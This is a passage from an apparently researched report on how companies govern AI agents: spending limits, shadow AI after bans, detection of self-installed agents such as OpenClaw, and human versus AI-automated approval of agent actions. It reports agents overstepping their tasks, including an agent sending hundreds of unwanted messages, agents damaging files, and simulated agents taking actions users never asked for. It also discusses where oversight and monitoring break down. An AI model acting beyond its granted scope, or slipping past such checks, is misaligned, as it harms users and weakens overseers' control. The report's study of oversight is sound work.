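Vendors have responded by adding spending limits alongside permissions. In June 2026, OpenAI let administrators set a default credit limit for a whole workspace and different limits for different groups, according to The Star's *OpenAI introduces enhanced usage analytics, AI spending controls for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026). Administrators could also see how much each person, product and model used.

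Anthropic gives an employee who belongs to several groups the permissions of all of them, but applies only the lowest of their spending limits. If the sales employee has a monthly limit of $200 and joins a pilot group with a limit of $50, she gains access to the pilot group's agent, but her monthly limit drops to $50.

Limits on people and groups do not cap all use. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product still in beta, charges its work in shared channels to the organisation rather than to any individual, so the administrator has to set a separate limit for that work.

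A tight spending limit can restrict agent use much as an off switch does, but it holds back the heaviest users and the longest tasks, whatever their risk. It therefore reduces exposure only to the extent that harm rises with the amount of use. An agent can forward a confidential file for very little money, while a harmless analysis of last year's sales might use up the month's budget.

Some companies are encouraging heavier use at the same time. KPMG found that 41% of the American executives would consider "token-maxxing", which means rewarding employees for using as many tokens as possible, often with a public ranking, while 22% opposed the idea. An administrator could end up enforcing a budget while a manager at the same company rewards employees for using it up.

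### Do regulated and smaller companies decide differently?

One comparison is consistent with regulated companies being more cautious about deploying agents. KPMG surveyed about 100 leaders in each of three American industries in May 2026. Only 19% of asset managers and private equity firms had deployed agents, while 52% were piloting them. Across all large American companies, 53% had deployed agents at about the same time. KPMG reported that in late 2025 technology, media and telecommunications companies led on deployment, while banks concentrated on risk and compliance.

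Banks do not fit the pattern. They face at least as much regulation as asset managers, but 56% of banking leaders reported that their employees were adopting agents, compared with 22% in asset management and private equity. The banking figure had been 23% a quarter earlier, and such a large jump in a sample of about 100 is a reason to be cautious about either number. Regulation probably has more effect on which data and decisions agents may handle than on whether a company uses them.

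Industry was also a weak predictor of use in the Copilot experiment. Average weekly use ranged from 27% in construction and manufacturing to 48% in telecommunications, a narrow range compared with the differences between individual firms. However, all the firms had volunteered for the study, so the most reluctant firms in each industry were missing.

The surveys leave out small companies almost entirely. KPMG's American sample starts at $1 billion in revenue and its global one at $50 million. The global results do not suggest that smaller companies lag. In March 2026, 32% of companies in the global survey were deploying and scaling agents and 27% were coordinating several of them, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026). Only 9% of the large American companies were coordinating several agents at the time. But the two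 samples differ in country as well as company size, and executives may not all mean the same thing by coordinating agents.

In a firm with 12 employees, by contrast, the owner may be the administrator, the security reviewer and the pilot group, and can approve an agent in an afternoon. This removes months of delay, but also most of the scrutiny.

### Do administrators judge risk or process requests?

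Turning agents off by default adds a second opinion on the danger of each agent if administrators weigh that danger themselves, but it only delays the agent's use if they mainly carry out what colleagues ask for.

Companies seem to place the judgment above the administrator. When KPMG asked its global sample who was ultimately accountable for business decisions that rely on AI, 24% said the chief executive or executive committee, and 29% said a named senior executive. The options did not include the people who manage the software. Being accountable for a decision made with AI is not quite the same as deciding to allow an agent, but the administrator who changes the setting is often carrying out somebody else's policy.

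Administrators may not have a company policy to follow. In a Deloitte survey, only 21% of leaders said their company had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. One AI leader Deloitte interviewed had discovered that their company had no clear list of the AI tools and models it was running. Without a policy, an administrator has to judge the risk alone or approve whatever looks normal.

Vendors encourage administrators to see themselves as promoters of AI. OpenAI's *Welcome to the For Work Admins Track!* (2026) tells them that they play "a critical role in helping your organization unlock the value of generative AI", though it also mentions security.

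Administrators' tools are increasingly suited to handling many requests. ChatGPT workspace administrators can now enable, install or disable up to 25 plugins at a time, although OpenAI tells them to review each plugin's dependencies before confirming.

OpenAI went further in August 2026 with a plugin that lets an administrator change permissions, groups and spending limits by asking in a conversation (*Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex*, 2026). The plugin can also monitor employees' requests to use a feature, approve those that meet criteria set in advance and send the exceptions to a person. An AI agent can therefore give employees access to AI agents without anyone reviewing the individual request.

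OpenAI limits the plugin to the authority of the administrator who uses it, and administrators can review changes with a broader impact before they take effect. OpenAI also reports that agents resolve about 45% of the company's IT support tickets. That figure covers IT problems of every kind, so it does not measure how many access decisions an AI could safely make.

Automatic approval may be no worse than the manual review it replaces. An administrator with 200 requests waiting may approve them all without reading them, while software applies the same criteria to every request. OpenAI's announcement does not give the share of requests that administrators refused, which would help show how much judgment they exercised. Even a very low share would not necessarily mean that they approved requests without judging them, because employees may not ask for things they expect to be refused.

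When approval is automatic, whoever writes the criteria makes the judgment. An administrator might check that sales staff can open only sales files, then decide that anyone in sales may use the agent. If a salesperson later joins a project that gives her access to personnel records and then requests the agent, the software will approve her request because she still meets the criteria.

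## When an employer blocks an agent, do employees use another one?

An administrator who blocks an agent controls only what employees do through the company's account. If the sales employee cannot have the agent she asked for, she might go back to writing her own e-mails, use another tool that her employer allows, or open a personal account on her phone. No one has published a good measurement of how often each happens. The closest evidence is about chatbots, a national ban, and what employees admit to in surveys.

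### How to measure substitution

A forecast needs the size of substitution, meaning the share of blocked use that reappears in another tool or account. Write *A* for the weekly hours employees spend using the agent and *E* for the weekly hours they spend using AI elsewhere. Then

substitution = (*E* when blocked − *E* when allowed) / (*A* when allowed − *A* when blocked).

Suppose a sales team uses an approved agent for 100 hours a week and personal AI accounts for another 20. The company blocks the agent, and personal use rises to 50 hours. Substitution is 30%, the 30-hour increase in personal use divided by the 100 blocked hours.

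The survey question "Have you ever used an unapproved AI tool?" cannot produce this figure. Everyone on the team could truthfully answer yes even though 70 of the 100 hours have disappeared. Their answers also wouldn't show what they would have done if the employer had allowed the agent.

Employees who lose access to one agent may switch to another that their employer approves. From 10 July 2026, Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Alibaba develops AI models itself, so its programmers probably had an approved alternative. Any work they moved to it would count as substitution but not as shadow AI.

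### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Because the ban was sudden and neighbouring countries had none, economists could compare Italian programmers with similar people who still had access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban using public GitHub records for about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. They looked mainly at releases, which are versions of a program that its developers consider ready for others to download. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of making a release fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days there was no clear difference between Italy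 and the other countries. Italians' searches for ways around the block and their use of circumvention tools both rose sharply. The researchers concluded that programmers lost time while they restored their access, then returned to normal.

The 50% figure is too uncertain for this to be strong evidence of substitution. Users made a release on only about 2.4% of days, and the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10% to roughly 90%. Broader measures of output did not clearly fall, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect. The estimate for the following days is also imprecise, so it does not show that output fully recovered.

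Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and counts a wider range of work. Circumvention still rose, but they found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to its mistakes, while experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

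*Beyond Code* (2025), another analysis of the same ban, found that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. The estimate covers only that week because people who got around the ban would make its effect look smaller. It too found that searches for tools for getting around the ban rose, then returned to their earlier level once Italy lifted it.

The studies disagree about whether output fell, and none of them measured how much ChatGPT use continued. Steady output could mean that programmers regained access, switched tools, or had never depended much on ChatGPT. Switching was easy because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard all remained available. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that some people were looking for a way back to ChatGPT within a working day of losing it.

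An employer's block is usually easier to get around than Italy's, but riskier to ignore. It usually leaves personal accounts working, so the sales employee would not need any special tool, but she could lose her job. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies prohibit circumvention tools on their devices and networks, so Italians may have used them mostly at home.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* comes closer to the right design. In this 2026 experiment, researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI while students studied. They gave each student a ChatGPT account and recorded activity in it, then asked students in an exit survey how much AI they had used. The survey could reveal whether students ignored the ban by using a different chatbot, which the account's records would miss. An employer could run the same comparison between teams, but for months instead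 of one session, since employees may take time to find an alternative or decide that the rule does not matter.

### How common is shadow AI?

Surveys show that a great deal of workplace AI use happens outside the tools employers provide. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. It also cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people around the world, in which 70% of employees who regularly used AI for work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Those figures total 112%, so at least 12% used both. An employer's refusal to provide a tool evidently doesn't fully explain why these people used public ones.

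In the same survey, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. That could include pasting a confidential document into an approved chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure the use of unapproved tools either.

PagerDuty, which sells software for managing digital operations, asked office workers more directly whether they had used AI tools that their employers did not allow. About two thirds said they had, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*. The share was 72% in companies with at least 1,500 employees and 60% in smaller ones, according to Lee in DigitalToday. A photo caption on Lee's article mistakenly gives 72% as the figure for all office workers.

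In Denmark, by comparison, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations, using a sample drawn from official registers. In late 2024, 43% of these workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, and another 21% said their employer allowed them. Only about 6% said their employer explicitly prohibited chatbots, so no more than about 6% could have been using one against an explicit ban.

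The Danish result suggests that much shadow AI takes place where the employer has made no clear decision. It does not prove PagerDuty wrong, because the country, date and wording all differ. Testing whether employees replace a blocked agent with another requires data on workers whose employer has just taken an agent away, rather than on workers who use ChatGPT because nobody has mentioned it.

Security vendors also often collect data from their own customers, who may have bought the product because they were already worried about unapproved software. One vendor examined nearly 10,000 developers' computing environments and found that just over half had at least one MCP server, a connector that links an AI system to outside tools. Developers are far more likely than accountants to install these connectors, so the figure doesn't represent employees in general. The same vendor says that security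 teams see only about a third of their organisation's AI use, but it has a commercial interest in that claim.

IBM's 2025 study is widely cited for finding that one in five organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, but the figure covers only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach. The share among all organisations must be lower unless every organisation has been breached.

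Surveys can also understate shadow AI. In the 48,000-person survey, 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI, and someone who hides it from a manager may also hide it from a researcher. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists AI features embedded in business software as one way shadow AI enters a company. An employee who clicks a new button in a familiar program might not realise that her employer never reviewed it.

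Interviews offer more insight into why people ignore a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that did not allow generative AI, and some of them admitted using it secretly. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop and keeping it off company devices. One felt forced to choose between hiding the tool and being slower at work. Another, who sometimes managed colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to unauthorised use. Eight people are too few to estimate how common this is, and these professionals may gain more from AI than their sighted colleagues do. If so, they also have a stronger reason to get around a block, since they lose more from it.

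The Danish data allow a crude guess at how much substitution occurs. Daily chatbot use in workplaces with no employer support was about a quarter of the level in the most supportive workplaces. The ratio rises to 43% when the measure is whether people had ever used a chatbot, which is another reason to distrust "ever" questions.

Most of the unsupportive employers had not banned anything, so a real ban might leave less use than this. But the supportive employers also promoted the tools, and an administrator's permission alone would produce less use to displace. Personal agents have also improved a lot since 2024. A forecaster could reasonably try substitution values from 10% to 50%, but that range is a judgement, and no study has measured substitution directly enough to narrow it.

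### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an example of an agent that reaches employees without going through an administrator. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created the open-source agent, which people install on their own computers. It can read e-mail, manage files, run commands and control the mouse and keyboard. Users can instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It launched in November 2025 and was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January.

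OpenClaw had no workspace or settings page, so no vendor's default applied to it at work. An administrator could have turned off every agent in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini without affecting OpenClaw. Vendors' controls over connected apps may not have helped much either, because an agent that operates the mouse and keyboard can, in principle, use any mailbox or customer database the employee already has open.

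Employers had to fall back on older methods, such as workplace bans. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told staff in early February 2026 not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said its restriction covered the internal network and work devices. It would not have covered a Kakao programmer who ran OpenClaw at home on a personal laptop, though any rule about company data would still have applied.

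Chinese authorities went further in March. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described notices warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required employees to get approval first. Staff at several of the organisations had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, which suggests that the authorities did not know who had.

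Demand outside these organisations stayed strong. Tencent and other Chinese companies released their own versions of OpenClaw with one-click installation, and some local governments offered subsidies to companies building on it. In mid-March, Gordon's *'Raise a lobster'* (2026) described people queuing to have it installed on their laptops. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use also kept growing there despite the warnings.

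Growth across a country is weak evidence that the bans failed, because it reveals little about use inside Kakao or a Chinese bank. Those employers have not published counts from before and after their bans. There is also little sign that people took up OpenClaw because an administrator had refused them something else. Many seem to have wanted it for its own sake. The episode shows that employees can get a powerful agent without involving their employer's software vendor, but not how many do so after a refusal.

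### What employers can see and close off

Agents are hard to detect on a work computer because many ordinary programs, such as software installers, also keep a connection to an online service and run commands. *Detecting Shadow AI* uses the term "behavioural twin" for an ordinary program that does the same things as an agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that looks only at behaviour cannot distinguish an agent from its twin.

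The researchers tested this on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs, and repeated the test five times. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless program as an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also tries to identify the service at the other end of the connection, flagged none of the harmless programs and, in most runs, found every agent. But in about two scans out of three, it missed an agent that worked on and off.

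The detector scans every hour, so it has repeated chances to find an agent that keeps running. If each scan has a one-in-three chance of finding the agent and the scans are independent, the agent would have only about a 4% chance of escaping all eight scans in a working day. An agent that someone uses once for ten minutes would often escape. The researchers consider the test too small to rank detectors, and a real company has far more varied software than one workstation.

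Microsoft now lets administrators detect AI agents from the pages they already use. The "Shadow AI" page in Microsoft 365 lists seven agents and AI apps that it can find on employees' computers, including OpenClaw and the desktop apps for ChatGPT and Claude (Microsoft, 2026). Administrators can see how many people and devices are using each one and when it was last active. With an additional network service, the page also shows how much data the agent has sent.

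As of August 2026, however, Microsoft could block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows computers that the employer managed through Intune. The page was still a preview, and customers needed one of Microsoft's more comprehensive licences and its security software on each device. An administrator also had to opt in, so protection against shadow AI was off by default. The evidence on security settings suggests that many administrators will leave it off.

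Some employees open personal ChatGPT accounts with their work e-mail addresses, and their employers cannot manage the company conversations in those accounts. When a company that has proved to OpenAI that it owns its e-mail domain adds such an employee to its Enterprise workspace, OpenAI requires the employee to either move the personal workspace into the company's or deactivate it. Since 23 October 2026, employees have had seven days to do so, and administrators cannot change that period.

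During the seven days before the deadline, an employee can keep using her personal workspace and export her conversations, but she cannot enter the company's workspace until she migrates. If she waits until the deadline, she spends another week using the account her employer wanted to replace. The exported conversations could also contain company information, which the migration does not retrieve.

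OpenAI's rule does not apply to workspaces without a verified domain. It also seems unlikely to cover accounts that employees open with private e-mail addresses, because owning a company domain gives the employer no claim over those addresses. It does not cover Claude, Gemini or agents that employees install themselves. Employees who use another vendor's product on their own laptops also avoid Microsoft's detector.

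Blocking an agent can make its use harder for an employer to see, because employees may move from a work computer to a personal one. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* therefore shows employees a notice and records that they acknowledged it, but doesn't block anything. It is unclear whether such notices change what employees do, but an employer that uses them at least has a record of which agents are on its machines.

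### Is unapproved use more dangerous?

An hour on a personal account does not carry the same risk as an hour with the company's agent. The main differences are these:

| | Approved agent | Personal account or self-installed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The employer can often retrieve logs | The employer usually has none |
| Data terms | The employer's contract with the vendor | Terms that the employee accepted |
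| Access | Connected mail and files, within limits an administrator sets | Whatever the employee pastes, uploads or lets it open |
| Stopping it | An administrator can turn it off | The employer must find it first |

Suppose the sales employee's approved agent sends a confidential discount to the wrong customer. If she uses ChatGPT's Enterprise version, her employer can retrieve the conversation through OpenAI's compliance service, even if she locked the chat to hide it from her ordinary history. An administrator can also use controls on connected apps to keep some content out of ChatGPT, such as e-mails with certain sensitivity labels. These controls don't prevent every mistake, but if someone reads the logs, the company can find out what happened and warn the customer whose discount the agent revealed.

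If an employer blocks an agent and an employee pastes a price list into a personal chatbot instead, the employer may never know. The employer cannot delete the conversation, and the employee will still have it if she leaves for a competitor. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

A personal chatbot has only the information an employee gives it and cannot send e-mail itself. Moving work from an approved agent to an unapproved chatbot therefore leads to fewer wrong actions but puts more data in places the employer does not control. A forecast that counts an hour with the chatbot as equal to an hour with the agent could be badly wrong about the effect of a block.

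A self-installed agent such as OpenClaw can act with all the permissions of the person who runs it, and no administrator has narrowed them. According to The Star, one user said that OpenClaw had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. Such an agent can also write scripts and schedule tasks that keep running after the employee has lost interest in it. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that these leftovers will multiply if agents create them faster than companies remove them, especially when some of the leftovers are agents too. This prediction comes from a simple model, and the researchers have not measured how many leftovers real employees' agents produce.

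There is little evidence on how much shadow AI actually costs. IBM found that breaches cost organisations with high levels of it $670,000 more on average. Those organisations may also have had weaker security in general, so approving their employees' tools might not have saved that money. An administrator needs to compare the agent she is about to refuse with whatever her colleagues would use instead. Refusing it probably reduces the risk if they would use a chatbot to draft the occasional e-mail, but approving a limited agent would be safer if they would run OpenClaw on a laptop with the customer database open.

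## Once an agent is allowed, how much do approval prompts limit it?

A forecaster can infer little about a sales agent's risk from an administrator's approval alone. One company may require an employee to confirm every e-mail before the agent sends it, while another may let the agent e-mail customers without asking anyone. Most of the evidence on how people answer approval prompts comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily.

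### From asking every time to never asking

An agent may ask for approval before every step, even reading a file, or only before making changes, or only before changes that look important, or never.

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI gave administrators a choice of such settings for the apps connected to ChatGPT. Under the default, "Important actions", ChatGPT read from apps freely but asked before doing anything that could have a real effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. The closest option today is "Allow low-risk actions", and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an e-mail as an example of an action that may need more review. The sales agent could therefore read the employee's whole inbox and every file she can open without asking her.

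ChatGPT's workspace agents have a stricter default. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, a person must approve any action that writes or changes data. But whoever builds the agent can change this default, and the builder's setting then applies to colleagues who use the agent.

Coding agents increasingly use an AI model, rather than a person, to answer approval prompts. On 26 October 2026, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot. A language model examines each request to run a command, use a file path or open a web address. Requests that it classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the developer decides the rest. Developers can also choose to approve requests by hand or to allow everything.

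Anthropic has made this kind of review the default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), in March the agent asked by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Auto mode, then an optional preview, uses a second model to check actions and block the risky ones. It became the default for individuals and small teams on 14 August. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the Visual Studio Code editor, except in organisations with the HIPAA configuration, which start with manual approval.

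*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 16 of 25 agent applications had no approval step for destructive tools, such as those that delete data. The result depends on which products are included. With seven closed-source applications added, slightly under half of the combinations of application and destructive tool ran without approval.

Prompting for every tool not marked as safe would cut that share to about 5%, but it would also produce many needless prompts. Among tools that looked risky but turned out not to be destructive, the share of combinations that require the user's approval would rise from about a third to more than four fifths.

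### How often do people say yes?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier, widely repeated figure was 93%. The difference does not establish a trend, because both the users and the prompts had changed.

OpenAI has comparable data on its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes replacing the human approver in Codex with a second AI agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where Codex needs no approval. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted an employee. The second agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three.

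Independent researchers have had to rely on developers' self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about approval prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its approval prompts much more closely than others do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Checking the code afterwards is no substitute for reviewing prompts, because a command can delete data or expose a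 password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Those developers may have used agents more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, many because they were completed implausibly fast.

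### Have people stopped looking, or is there little to see?

An approval rate of 97% could mean that users click without reading, or that they read every request and nearly all are harmless. The rate alone cannot separate the two. Write *h* for the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* for the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and *f* for the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

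refusal rate = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*.

The share of requests a user refuses does not show how well she catches dangerous ones. If 3% of requests were dangerous, a user who refused all of those and no others would have a refusal rate of 3%. Another user would also refuse about 3% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous and she missed six out of seven of those, but refused 3% of the harmless ones because she had changed her mind about the task.

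Most requests are probably harmless. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which does not get tired or bored, approved 99% of the requests it received. It also agreed with about 99% of a sample of approvals made by employees, although the agent and the employees could both be wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents running on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test.

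The best evidence that people stop reading approval prompts comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve would have stopped just six more commands than auto mode alone.

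The testers probably took less care than people do at work, because they were using someone else's test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate fatigue if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify its new default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval prompts do not keep people safe, but pointed to the 11% that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

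People did much better in an independent experiment with fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these.

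Participants were also selective. While 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People who answered without reading would not have produced that difference. But Yan's prompts were in plain language, and with only 18 of them, participants had little time to tire. Some may also have wanted the extra help, in which case approving it was not a mistake.

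The two explanations can both be true, and one probably leads to the other. Because nearly every request is harmless, people learn that reading them is a waste of time, which leaves them unprepared for the rare one that matters. Suppose the sales employee sees 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so that she meets a dangerous one about every 20 working days. If she refuses 14% of the dangerous requests, as the testers did, she will approve one about every 23 working days. At the 60% refusal rate of Yan's participants, that becomes one every 50 working days.

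### What would interruptions, reversals and errors reveal?

Users can supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting, without approving each step. In its February study, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work between stops), while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent's work instead of approving each action.

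Most interruptions seem to be about getting the job done, though it is plausible that users are also guarding against harm. The most common reason in Anthropic's data, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. To show that users are guarding against harm, a vendor would need to count how often they interrupt just before a harmful action and how often they fail to.

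How often people undo actions they have approved would be more informative than how often they approve them. People should seldom undo approved actions if most requests are harmless, but if they are clicking without reading, they should often approve an action within a second and undo it soon afterwards. Response times would also help, because someone who reads prompts should spend longer on a request to delete a folder than on one to open it. Vendors could measure both from their logs.

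People may also read a prompt without understanding what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, approving a routine-looking setup script authorises any code it contains. These figures cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong.

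Anthropic compared manual approval with automatic review (auto mode) in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their most delicate work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that Anthropic's systems did not flag.

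An employer could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some teams to manual approval and others to automatic review. It could then plant requests that look dangerous but do nothing if approved, and count how many each system stops. Security departments already test staff in a similar way with fake phishing e-mails.

### Why people abandon a cautious default

Most of the Word settings that Spool's volunteers left alone never bothered anyone, but an agent that asks before every action reminds the user of its default many times a day, and each prompt takes time to answer. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 13 minutes, not counting the time needed to return to other work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said manual approval defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every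 10 seconds I have to click something".

Anthropic's February study of millions of interactions found that more experienced Claude Code users used automatic approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. These figures come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, when the default was still manual approval.

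Experience may not explain the whole increase. A user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months before publication, so the most experienced users were also among the heaviest, and they may have disliked prompts from the start. More than half of experienced users' sessions may still have involved some manual approval, which suggests that the default still influences some users even if it irritates them.

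By August, Anthropic was reporting that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. About 62% of users had bypassed prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were so broad that they let the agent run almost anything. A developer in manual mode may therefore rarely see a prompt, so the number of people in manual mode overstates how many are checking their agent's actions.

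Leaving the default is also unusually easy. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command in manual mode, one of the answers it offers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Users can therefore change the setting from the same prompt that annoys them, while the phone users described earlier struggled to find settings in hidden menus.

People nevertheless like the idea of being asked. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked to take actions beyond its task, they approved 67% of the requests. People can choose "ask" without any extra effort when they set the rules, but they have to spend time and effort answering the prompts later.

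Users are therefore likely to change a default of asking every time as they use the agent more, even if no administrator changes it. Automatic review should last longer as a default, because users who see few prompts have little reason to look for the setting.

### What can an administrator lock?

Administrators can slow this drift, but they do not have the same control over every product:

| Product | What an administrator can set | What others can still decide |
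|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | When ChatGPT asks, for the whole workspace and for each app | Employees answer each prompt but cannot save a lasting "Always allow" |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Which apps and actions are available | The agent's builder decides when it asks |
| GitHub Copilot | The starting mode, and whether "Allow all" and assisted permissions are available | Developers can switch to any mode still available |
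| Claude Code | The starting mode, and whether auto mode and bypassing prompts are available | Developers can switch to any mode still available |

Setting the mode developers start in restricts them much less than removing a mode. If an administrator makes manual approval the starting mode in Copilot but leaves "Allow all" available, a developer who is tired of prompts can switch to "Allow all". Anthropic lets administrators disable both auto mode and bypass mode in Claude Code so that developers cannot turn them on. OpenAI is stricter about connected apps. It says the standard workspace-wide menu does not offer "Allow all actions", though an administrator may be able to choose that option for an individual app.

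Requiring manual approval for an agent's actions doesn't ensure that people pay attention to the prompts. If the testers' results carry over to real work, a company that bans automatic review and relies on tired employees could let more dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and they are more likely to read those prompts if they haven't already answered many others that day.

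For the few actions where a mistake would be too harmful, an administrator can block the action instead of leaving employees to approve or reject it. A rule in Claude Code that forbids a command applies in every mode, even when the developer has bypassed prompts. Similarly, if the administrator turns off the sales agent's ability to send mail, the employee can no longer send a message through that app by carelessly approving it, but she has to send every e-mail herself.

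## How can defaults be used to forecast the spread of agents?

Approval prompts and blocked actions affect how risky each of an agent's tasks is. The total risk also depends on how many people use the agent and for how long. A forecaster can estimate the number of users in steps:

active users = licensed users × share whose administrator allows the agent × share of those who start × share of those who continue.

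Suppose 1,000 employees at many different companies have licences for software that includes the sales agent. These are rough values for six months after its release:

| Factor | Middle value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator allows it, if off by default | 26% | 11% to 45% |
| Administrator allows it, if on by default | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| Employee starts using it | 65% | 40% to 90% |
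| Employee continues to use it weekly | 40% | 20% to 60% |

With every factor at the middle of its range, the forecast is about 68 weekly users if the agent is off by default and 234 if it is on. These figures fall to 9 and 64 with every factor at the bottom of its range, and rise to about 240 and 510 with every factor at the top.

The agent has about 3.5 times as many users when it is on by default. This ratio is steadier than the number of users because it does not depend on the last two rows of the table, provided they are the same under both defaults. They may differ, because an administrator who enables an agent has often had requests for it, so more of her colleagues will start using it. The true ratio is therefore probably somewhat lower.

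### What informs each factor?

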